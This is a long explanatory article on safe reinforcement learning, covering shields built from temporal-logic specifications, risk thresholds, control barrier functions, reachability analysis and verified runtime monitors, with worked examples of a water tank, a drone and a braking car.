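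Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, deal with that weakness by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state, so the estimates remain valid if the agent starts visiting some states more often. Because the data are limited, they also put a confidence interval around each rate. For example, a network that classifies 1,000 images of one position without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The safety guarantee holds only if the true rates lie within the intervals, so it could fail if fog or a dirty lens makes errors more common. The calculation was also too slow for the largest of their test problems. A version based on sampling needs less computation and could handle larger models, but it doesn't have the same proof.

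### Why "eventually" is different

"Eventually reach the dock" is a liveness property, not a safety property. No finite stretch of behaviour proves that the robot has broken this rule, because it might still reach the dock however long it has wandered around.

The "until" operator (U) includes a liveness property that is easy to miss. The formula "still U gate" requires the robot to stay still until the gate is closed, and it also requires the gate to be closed at some point. If the gate never closes, a robot that waits forever violates the formula. The "weak until" operator (W) drops this second requirement and is usually the right choice for a precaution.

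Safety properties alone may permit an agent to do nothing, so designers normally rely on the reward to make it pursue its goal. If they need a guarantee that it will reach the goal, they can add a deadline. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, since any failure is visible after 30 minutes. But a safeguard can enforce the deadline only if the agent can meet it whatever the environment does.

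They can also forbid the agent from entering any state in which the goal has become impossible. For example, a delivery drone must not drain its battery before it arrives. This keeps the goal within reach but doesn't make the agent pursue it. The *Communications* article notes that this restriction can be enough if the agent keeps exploring, as an ε-greedy agent does, because it will eventually try every permitted action. Without such an assumption, the safeguard sometimes has to force the agent towards its goal. It is hard to know when to do this, because the agent might have been about to go there anyway. One approach assigns a penalty to each intervention and each failure, and weighs them against each other.

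### How a specification goes wrong

The tank's specification covers its water level and valve but not the water's temperature. If the agent also controlled the heater, it could boil the water while the violation count stayed at zero. Nobody would notice the omission until someone got hurt or thought to measure the temperature.

A rule can also cover a harm but measure it badly. The three-second rule is meant to limit wear on the valve, but it lets the valve switch every three seconds all day, which is 28,800 times. If the inflow is 2 litres a second and the outflow 1 litre, this pattern adds 3 litres while the valve is open and removes 3 while it is closed, so the level limits don't prevent it either. The first sign of trouble would probably be a worn-out valve. A limit on switches per hour would be closer to what the designers want, and an automaton can count those too.

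Rules that are too strict are easier to notice. Suppose a cautious engineer raises the minimum time from 3 seconds to 60. Opening the valve could then add 120 litres to a 100-litre tank, but keeping it closed could let the tank run dry. No controller can rule out both, so before training starts, a program that looks for safe actions will fail to find a safe way to run the tank. The *Communications* article advises lowering the safety requirements if possible.

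Sometimes only a few states have no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues call these "stuck" states and show that they can occur when a safeguard looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. They suggest checking before deployment how often the system reaches them. If the system can stop or hand control to a person, a stuck state can serve as an early warning.

### Translating rules from ordinary language

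People who know what a machine must not do rarely know temporal logic, so researchers have tried to automate the translation of requirements into formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six large language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The success rate on a single attempt ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa think the single-attempt rate matters most in industry, because picking out the correct formula from several attempts would probably require some knowledge of temporal logic.

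About a quarter of the formulas were wrong. The most common fault, which they counted 32 times, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could come out true even though the requirement was being violated, which is especially dangerous in a safeguard. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini translated it as

$$\mathbf{G}\big((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,p\big)$$

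Here a means that an automatic mode is active, e and h stand for the two conditions, and p means that override is permitted. When e or h is true, the "if" part is false, so the implication is true whether or not p is. So the formula allows override in these cases, which the requirement forbids. To forbid it, the arrow has to point the other way, from X p to the conditions. Across all six models, only 17 per cent of attempts at this requirement succeeded.

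Automatic checks miss most errors of this sort. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a translator on about 200,000 requirements from 13 fields and used a program to reject formulas that were malformed, contradictory or always true. Of the formulas, 86 per cent passed, but only 28 per cent meant the same as the reference formula. The checks caught 28 per cent of the errors. In a sample of 100 errors that got through, 41 were operators applied to the wrong part of the formula, and 28 were confusions between similar operators, most often "weak until" in place of "until".

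The success rates in the two studies are not directly comparable. Quansah and Bonnah required logical equivalence with one reference formula, and some of their formulas were deeply nested. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that matched the requirement's meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) points out that an earlier evaluation counted only the expert's intended meaning as correct, even when an ambiguous sentence had another plausible reading. That stricter standard is reasonable for a safeguard, because a plausible misreading can still let an accident happen.

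Translators also have to connect the words to the right symbols. English and colleagues tested this in simulated warehouse, traffic and rescue settings. When they replaced the phrases in each sentence with placeholders, the best system translated the logic perfectly. When it also had to find the phrases and match them to the environment, for instance by recognising that a "long chair" was the object labelled "bench", its accuracy fell to between 46 and 60 per cent. The tests used small, older language models, so current ones may do better.

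Examples can supply some of the knowledge a written rule lacks. Waga and colleagues kept the specification fixed but had a program learn a model of the system from the agent's runs. The program treated similar situations alike, so it could block some bad actions the agent had not yet tried. This significantly reduced undesired events in training, but the program could not predict a danger unlike anything the agent had experienced.

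People can also write examples to test a specification before training begins. English and colleagues provide one trace that should pass and one that should fail for every formula in their dataset. An engineer who cannot read LTL could do the same for the tank by writing "closed, open, open, open, closed" as a trace that should pass and "closed, open, open, closed" as one that should fail. For the override requirement, a single trace in which EMCON is active and override is permitted would have exposed GPT 5-mini's mistake.

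## Computing a shield from a model

Before training starts, a program can compute a shield from a specification and a model of the environment. The shield removes or replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. The water tank's shield, for example, has to stop the agent from opening the valve at 95 litres. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for ordinary control systems in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them for learning agents.

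### Searching backwards from the mistakes

The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For the tank, it only has to describe how much the water level can change in a second with the valve open or closed. It can omit the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn about. It doesn't need probabilities either, but it must include every change that could happen in the real tank.

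The calculation has five steps:

1. Combine the model with the automaton that checks the specification. A combined state of the tank consists of a water level and the valve's recent history. Alshiekh and colleagues' version has 602 such states.
2. Treat the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent picks an action, and the opponent picks any outcome that the model permits.
3. Mark every state that already violates the specification.
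4. Work backwards. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent can move to a marked state. Repeat this until a round adds no new states.
5. The unmarked states are the safe set, also called the winning region. In each of them, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the safe set.

If $D_0$ is the set of states marked in step 3, step 4 repeatedly computes

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ has a possible outcome in } D_i \,\}$$

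The search must end, because there are finitely many states, and it takes time proportional to the size of the combined model.

A person can check the answer for the tank by hand. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. Opening it at 93 litres therefore gives at most 99, but opening it at 94 could give 100, which the specification forbids. Closing it for three seconds can remove 3 litres, so closing is safe at 4 litres but not at 3. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has the same limits, 93 and 4, although neither number appears in the specification.

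### A drone near a building

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a delivery drone flying over a grid, with columns numbered from west to east and rows lettered from south to north. A wind from the southwest can push the drone off course. If it flies north from 4A, it may reach 4B as intended or end up in 5B. If it flies east from 3A, it may reach 4A as intended or end up in 4B.

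To run the algorithm by hand, suppose the wind works this way everywhere, a building fills cells 5A to 5D, and the drone can only fly north or east.

| Round | Newly marked cells | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5A, 5B, 5C, 5D | The building is here |
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | Flying north or east can hit the building |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | Flying north or east can lead to 4A, 4B or 4C |
| 3 | 2A | Flying north or east can lead to 3A or 3B |
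| 4 | None | The search ends |

Cell 1A is in the safe set, but the shield allows only north there, because flying east could take the drone to 2A. From 2A, the wind could push it northeast three times, through 3B and 4C and into the building at 5D. A simpler safeguard that checked only one step ahead would allow both actions in 3B, since neither can make the drone hit the building immediately. It would not detect the danger until the drone reached 4C, where no safe action is left.

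### The guarantee and its assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield always has at least one permitted action and never violates the specification, from its first action in training onwards. The guarantee doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it also holds for an untrained or badly designed agent.

The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

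The proof assumes that the agent starts in the safe set. If the tank holds 99 litres and the valve opened one second ago, the switching rules forbid closing it and the tank may overflow, so a shield installed at that moment cannot guarantee safety. The proof also assumes that the shield always has access to the current state and checks every action, including those taken after training.

The most demanding assumption is that the model covers everything the real environment can do. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a second, the guarantee no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, because no shield can guard against behaviour that its model rules out. After that, their shield permits every action, so designers should have it set off an alarm or shut the system down.

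### Blocking before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and the agent picks one. In 1A, the drone's list contains only north. The learning algorithm has to accept such a list, and common algorithms such as PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that do.

A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. But the designers have to decide on a fallback action.

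*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several possible fallbacks: a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action that the agent values most. A fixed fallback has to be safe wherever the shield might use it. The tank has no such action, because closing the valve is unsafe at 3 litres and opening it is unsafe at 94. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent rank several actions so that the shield can carry out the first safe one.

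Replacing an action complicates learning. Suppose the staircase robot chooses east at the top of the stairs, and a post-shield sends it west to the dock, where it earns 10 points. The robot should credit the 10 points to west, the action it carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of treating the blocked action, east:

- Give it a penalty, so the robot learns to avoid it without falling. There is still no guarantee that the finished policy never chooses it.
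- Give it the same 10 points. East then looks as good as west, and the finished policy may well choose it at the edge.

Both methods are safe while the shield is in place, and both need it to remain after training. A learning algorithm that isn't given information about the replacement will use the second method by default.

A learning algorithm that eventually finds the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process will also eventually find the best policy that a shield permits, because the shield and the environment together form another such process. This argument requires the shield's rules to stay the same throughout training. It doesn't cover a shield that tightens or relaxes its limits as the agent improves, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions as an option. If the rules depend on the past, as the tank's valve rules do, the agent must also be able to observe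 the shield's internal state.

### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. If any sensor might fail at any moment, an opponent who controls the sensors can always force an accident, so the safe set is empty. Designers can then add probabilities to the model and have the shield block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

Let $x_h(s)$ be the least possible chance of a violation within h steps of state s, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can. It is 1 if s is already a violation. Otherwise $x_0(s)$ is 0, because no steps remain, and for larger h

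$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\; x_{h-1}(s')$$

where $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is the risk of action a. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε.

Suppose the wind pushes the drone off course 5 per cent of the time. From 4C, flying north has a 5 per cent risk of hitting the building; if the drone misses it, it is past the danger. From 4B, flying north has a 5 per cent risk of an immediate crash and a 95 per cent chance of reaching 4C, so the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75 per cent. The same calculation gives the other values, provided h is at least four.

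| Cell | Risk of flying north | Risk of flying east |
|---|---|---|
| 4C | 5% | 100% |
| 4B | 9.75% | 100% |
| 4A | 14.3% | 100% |
| 3B | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 3A | 0.7% | 14.0% |

In the game against an opponent, all these cells were outside the safe set. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the shield lets the drone fly north from 3A, 3B and 4C. In 4A and 4B, neither action meets the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's shields then allow only the least risky action, so the drone would still fly north.

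The horizon h also matters. With a one-step horizon, the risk of flying north from 4A appears to be 5 per cent, but the true risk is 14.3 per cent. An unlimited horizon can make the shield useless, because a small but persistent risk eventually adds up to near certainty, and the shield then blocks every action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests basing h on the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time that an emergency procedure takes.

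### Why a threshold per decision does not limit the total

With a threshold of 5 per cent, the drone can still crash more than 5 per cent of the time, because the calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the present step. The shield repeats this assumption at the next step, without counting the risk the agent has already taken.

Suppose the drone can choose at every step between a safe route and a shortcut with a 5 per cent risk of a crash. The shield allows the shortcut each time, because the drone could take the safe route from then on. If it takes the shortcut at each of 20 steps, the chance of a crash is

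$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Keeping the total at 5 per cent over 20 such steps would require a threshold of about 0.26 per cent.

A shield could instead track the risks the drone has taken and block the shortcut once the drone has used up its allowance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent for past risks even when those risks caused no harm. It therefore accepts the per-decision threshold, but acknowledges that a shielded agent may exceed the overall limit.

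When the risk limit is zero, the ordinary shield guarantees it and never interferes with a policy that already meets it. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can do both for every problem if the limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

Their proof uses a small example. A coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor, and each corridor offers one safe action and one that always causes an accident. The limit is a 50 per cent chance of an accident. A policy that takes the bad action in only one corridor meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. When the robot is about to take the bad action on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that takes the bad action only on the left. If it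 allows the action, it has to block the bad action on the right to stay within the limit, and then it interferes with the policy that takes the bad action only on the right.

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the paths that the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those paths. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their tests it was about as strict as a shield that allows no risk.

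Their more useful proposal is to add permissions one at a time. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a record of each choice the agent wanted to make and what had happened before it. For each choice, the program calculates the worst total risk if the shield also allowed it, and adds the permission only if that total stays within the limit. In the corridor example, it would allow whichever bad action came first in the record and block the other.

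The record can also grow during training, but the program may add permissions only between episodes. If it added them during an episode, it could allow the bad action on the left whenever the robot went left, and the bad action on the right whenever it went right. Each decision would look acceptable, but the robot would have an accident in every episode.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on small simulated tasks with three kinds of agent. The table shows three results for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. Each entry gives the chance of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

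| Task and limit | No risk allowed | Threshold per decision | Built from recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 1.0% / 79% |
| Delivery drone, 20% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Larger drone task, 20% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 20.0% / 74% |

In the power-management task, the per-decision threshold blocked none of the agent's choices, and the violation rate was almost 50 times the limit. In the larger drone task, the violation rate stayed within the limit, and the threshold allowed more of the agent's choices than the new shield did. But nothing in the threshold's design guaranteed that the violation rate would stay within the limit.

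The new shields need an exact model of the whole task, and they often need tens of thousands of recorded choices before they become permissive. Their limit also applies to each episode separately, not to the whole training run.

### Effects on learning

A shield keeps the agent out of dangerous states, so the agent spends more of its training time on useful experience. But it can slow learning by keeping the agent away from states it could have learned from.

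Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a driving task, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank, and found mostly benefits. The computation times they reported were all about two seconds or less. In the driving task, a car had to circle a block without hitting a wall. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations and made no difference to the score.

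How blocked actions were handled affected the results. In the larger grid world, the only version of the agent that found the best route ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. Agents that named a single action, or that received penalties, settled on worse routes.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two demonstrations with the delivery drone, both using pre-shields. In the first, the drone has to avoid buildings and a second drone. In the model, the second drone actively tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone actually flies. Over five training runs, the shielded agent had no collisions and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

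In the second demonstration, the wind in each cell has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes in training, as expected. The routes that the agents learned also differed:

- Without a shield, the drone took the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings.
- With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept a little further away from them.
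- With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round and earned less reward.

The agent learned faster and earned higher rewards with the two shields that allowed some risk than with no shield or the strictest one. But a horizon of 20 steps and a threshold of 0.05 are the same as in the 64 per cent calculation, so the shield did not guarantee the low crash rate, which resulted from how the agent behaved on this map.

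Pranger and Könighofer wrote a library, Tempestpy, that lets researchers add a shield to standard training programs in a few lines of code. They demonstrated it in two small grid worlds, averaging over five runs. In the first, the agent has to cross tiles next to lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the second, the agent has to get past a patrolling adversary. With a threshold of 0, it soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary.

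These experiments show that shields work when the model is right, but they are weak evidence about what happens when it is wrong. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model from the simulated environment, so the model always matches it. Alshiekh and colleagues also used exact models for their grid worlds. Applications to robots and self-driving cars are recent, and each needs a model written by hand.

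### Removing the shield after training

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how training with a shield affects an agent's later play. They trained agents on a two-player version of Snake, in which a snake loses if it runs into its opponent or itself. Some agents trained without a shield, some with a shield that only blocked dangerous moves, and some with an "informed" shield that also deducted 100 points for each blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

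| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

All the agents did about equally well with a shield, and none lost a game through a collision. When the shield was removed, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best. The penalties helped the agents that had trained with a shield, but those agents still did worse. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalties didn't help more because the shield penalises a move several steps before the collision it might cause, which makes the reason for the penalty harder to learn.

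An agent that is shielded only during training is therefore likely to be less safe once the shield is removed. If the shield cannot stay in place, the agent needs to learn to avoid the danger in some other way, for example by making mistakes in simulation.

### Large environments

The number of states grows very quickly as a model becomes more detailed. One robot on a floor of 100 squares has 100 possible positions, but four robots have 100 million combinations of positions. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their software has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

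The usual remedy is to leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, although real applications may need far more.

Könighofer and colleagues' method, online shielding, computes the shield in the time between decisions instead of computing all of it in advance. While the snake travels along a corridor, the program examines only the situations that could arise shortly after the next crossing. With a horizon of 17 steps, the calculation always took less than a second in their tests. At 20 steps, it averaged less than a second but could take about three. In an earlier study, computing a shield in advance for a similar game took about six hours with a horizon of only 10 steps.

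Computation time still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the program may not finish before the agent reaches the crossing. The method therefore suits agents that can safely wait, such as a service robot in a corridor. It also misses dangers beyond the horizon, so the agent may reach a place where every option is risky.

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each new obstacle changes the specification. Recomputing the whole shield every time may take too long, and preparing a shield in advance for every combination of obstacles is impractical, since 20 possible obstacles have about a million combinations. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) instead prepares one shield for each possible obstacle, 20 in this example, and combines the ones needed while the robot is moving.

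The combined shield starts with the actions that every relevant shield allows. Some of these actions may still lead the robot to a place where one shield allows only a left turn and another allows only a right turn. The program therefore searches backwards again and removes any action that could lead to such a dead end.

The robot also has to treat everything beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe. It keeps using its current shield, which holds it within the area it can see, until the program finds a new one that covers its position. This kept the robot safe in every simulated test. Preparing the shields took a few minutes, and updating them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing them from scratch. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable only because the old shield protects the robot in the meantime. The method divides continuous space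 into a grid, whereas the safeguards in the next section are designed for continuous motion.

### When the shield cannot observe everything

A shield uses the current state to determine which actions are safe, but sensors may not reveal that state completely. A cautious shield can keep a list of all the states that fit the observations so far and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. The aircraft on the taxiway in the previous section followed this rule with its set of possible positions.

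Sometimes no action passes the test. Suppose the tank's valve is open and free to switch, and a faulty gauge means the tank could hold either 3 litres or 98. The tank may run dry at 3 litres unless the valve stays open, and may overflow at 98 unless it closes. The shield must prevent this situation from arising, so it has to search backwards through sets of possible states, and even 20 states can form about a million sets.

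*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem of choosing actions under partial observation as hard or even undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. It adds that a shield doesn't need a perfect solution, because it can block some safe actions as long as it never allows an unsafe one. In a 2023 paper, Steven Carr and colleagues used this approach on non-trivial examples, and their shields guaranteed safety and sometimes also sped up learning. Such a shield can allow fewer actions when the sensors reveal less, so better sensors may help the agent more than a better algorithm.

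## Keeping a moving machine within safe limits

The shields in the previous section need a model with a finite list of states. A car's position and speed can take any value within a range, so to use such a shield, designers have to divide each range into cells and treat each cell as one state.

Large cells can make a safe car look unsafe. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. One step of full braking then lowers its speed by 0.5 m/s. If each cell covers 1 m/s, a car in the cell from 9 to 10 m/s may still be in that cell after the step. The backward search assumes the worst outcome at every step, so in the model the brakes never slow the car, and no distance from a wall is safe. Smaller cells solve this problem, but their number grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine. A drone that can only fly in a vertical plane has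 six: two coordinates, its tilt, and the rate at which each changes. With 100 cells for each quantity, the model has a trillion states.

Control engineers usually describe the safe set with a formula. A safety filter uses the formula to check each action and changes the unsafe ones, usually as little as possible.

### A car approaching a wall

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres. If d is the distance to a wall, the car can still avoid the wall as long as

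$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0$$

The safe set consists of all combinations of d and v that satisfy this condition, and h is the safety margin in metres.

Suppose an agent is learning to drive, and its car is 12 m from a wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s. The agent chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s². A safety filter calculates where the car would be 0.1 seconds later and whether it could then stop before hitting the wall.

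| Situation | Distance left | Speed | Needed to stop at 5 m/s² | Needed to stop at 4.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.00 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.00 m | 11.11 m |
| After accelerating once | 10.99 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m | 11.56 m |
| After accelerating twice | 9.96 m | 10.4 m/s | 10.82 m | 12.02 m |

If the car can brake at up to 5 m/s², the filter lets the agent accelerate once but blocks its second attempt. The filter could then brake fully as a fallback, or it could make the smallest change that keeps the car safe, which is to brake at about 2.1 m/s². This gentler braking leaves the car 9.98 m from the wall with a stopping distance of 9.98 m, so only full braking is safe after that.

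If the brakes give only 4.5 m/s², then after accelerating once the car needs 11.56 m to stop but has only 10.99 m. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall at about 2.3 m/s. The filter's model overestimated the braking, although its arithmetic was correct. A filter that assumed 4.5 m/s² would have blocked the first acceleration, when the car could still stop in time.

Designers therefore have to assume the weakest braking that could occur, including on a wet road with worn brakes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers can check a model against recordings of the real machine. The filter also needs position and speed measurements with known error limits. However, assuming weaker braking means allowing more distance to stop. If the designers assume 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, which puts its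 starting position outside the safe set.

Moving obstacles make it harder to guarantee complete safety, because a person could step out a metre in front of a car. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for a weaker requirement, under which a collision doesn't count as a violation if someone else made it unavoidable.

### Control barrier functions

The margin h is an example of a control barrier function. Such a function is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and from every safe state the machine must have an action that keeps the function from falling too fast. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use this condition for a machine that acts in steps:

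$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

The designers choose η, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the largest share of the margin h the machine may use up in one step. If h starts at zero or above, this limit keeps it from ever becoming negative.

Lower values of η make the filter intervene earlier. The car starts with a margin of 2 m. With η at 1, the next margin only has to be at least zero, so the car may accelerate. With η at 0.5, the next margin must be at least 1 m, so the car may keep its speed but not accelerate. With η at 0, the margin may not shrink, so the car must brake fully straight away.

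The function h works as a barrier function because full braking leaves it unchanged, so the car always has at least one action that meets the condition. Distance alone would not work. A car half a metre from the wall at 10 m/s has a positive distance but cannot brake in time to keep it positive.

To find the smallest correction, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If the agent proposes action u, the filter looks for a correction a that solves

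$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon}\; \|a\| + K\epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t) - \epsilon$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the model predicts after u + a, and u + a must be within the machine's physical limits. The number ε measures any shortfall in safety. K is very large, for example 10¹², so the filter accepts a shortfall only when no available action avoids one. Because it can accept a shortfall, the filter always returns an answer, but if ε is above zero, it guarantees only that the machine stays within a larger set of states than the designers wanted. For the car, that set can include a margin of −1 m, which means a collision.

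When the action has a proportional effect on the next state and the safe set has flat boundaries, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve quickly. The car's safe set has a curved boundary, so its calculation would need an approximation or a more general method.

Finding a valid h is usually harder than using it. Krasowski and colleagues note that it is especially hard around moving obstacles, and that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of quantities describing the machine.

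### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set directly from a model of the machine and limits on the disturbances it may face. It is the continuous counterpart of a shield's backward search. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest forbidden state, with a negative value inside the forbidden region. The method computes

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{actions}}\;\min_{\text{disturbances}}\;\min_{t \ge 0}\;\ell(s(t))$$

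V(s) is the closest the machine will come to the forbidden region, starting from state s, if it acts as safely as possible under the worst possible disturbances. The safe set is all states where V is zero or positive.

The car's safest behaviour is to brake fully. If the brakes may slow it by anything between 4.5 and 5 m/s², the worst case is 4.5, and V is d − v²/9. V is 0.89 m at the start and −0.57 m after one acceleration, so a filter based on V blocks the first acceleration.

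For most machines, V is harder to write down. A program has to solve a differential equation for it, usually at every point of a grid, so the computation again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues give four state variables as the practical limit, which rules out the drone, since it has six. But the program does this work in advance, so the filter only has to look up the result while the machine is moving.

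The method works with safe sets of any shape. The filter doesn't change the agent's actions inside the safe set, but at the boundary it replaces the agent's action with the one that leads most directly back inside. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Jaime Fisac and colleagues argue that this replacement works better in uncertain real environments than making the smallest possible correction.

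For machines with more state variables, set-based reachability uses simple geometric shapes to enclose all the states the machine could reach. With most kinds of shape, the amount of computation grows much more slowly as variables are added, but the method can't represent every safe set.

### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive safety filter doesn't need the whole safe set in advance. It only needs a terminal set, a smaller group of states where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, this could be standing still in front of the wall. At each step, the filter does the following:

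1. It searches for a plan of L actions that starts as close as possible to the agent's choice, passes only through safe states and ends in the terminal set.
2. If it finds one, the machine carries out the first action, and the filter stores the rest as a backup.
3. If it doesn't find one, the machine carries out the next action from the stored plan.

The car's first plan is to accelerate for one step and then brake for 21. The car accelerates, and the filter stores the 21 braking steps. If the next search fails, the car starts to brake.

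The plan has to be long enough for the car to stop. No ten-step plan can stop the car from 10 m/s, so with only ten steps the filter would find no permitted action, even with the wall a kilometre away. Longer plans take more computation, and the filter has to search again at every decision. If disturbances are possible, the plan must work for all of them. Krasowski and colleagues note that for fast machines, this often limits the method to linear models. Moving obstacles are also a problem, because a place that was safe to stop in may not remain safe.

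The Simplex architecture is older and simpler, with one fixed backup controller. An unverified advanced controller runs the machine most of the time. A monitor switches to the backup, which is simple and trusted, before the machine leaves the region from which the backup can recover. For a learning car, the agent would be the advanced controller and full braking the backup. This approach takes very little computation, but the car brakes at 5 m/s² when 2.1 m/s² would have been enough.

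### Proving the rule and monitoring the model

In the table, the stopping rule works for one car on one approach. With a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, researchers can prove that such a rule works for every speed, distance and braking rate that meets its stated conditions.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), use a prover called KeYmaera X to verify statements of the form

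$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\,\text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}$$

Here "ctrl" lists the control decisions that the rule permits, and "plant" contains the differential equations for the machine's motion. The statement means that if the machine starts in a state satisfying "init", it will be in a safe state after any number of cycles, each consisting of a decision followed by motion. Engineers do most of the work before training, when they write the model and complete the proof.

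A second tool, ModelPlex, turns the proven statement into two checks that use only arithmetic. The controller monitor tests whether the rule permits a proposed action. The model monitor tests whether the machine's last movement matched the equations. In Fulton and Platzer's method, justified speculative control, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor, as long as the last movement matched the model. Otherwise, it may choose any action, as with Alshiekh and colleagues' shield. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe throughout training if the model is accurate.

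One test of the method used simulated cruise control, in which an agent learned by Q-learning to follow another car. When the model was accurate, the agent never entered an unsafe state during training. After 100,000 training steps, the learned policies were run from 12,848 starting states. A second version of the experiment added a disturbance missing from the model, a 5 per cent chance that the gap between the cars would suddenly shrink.

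| Agent | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, extra disturbance | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
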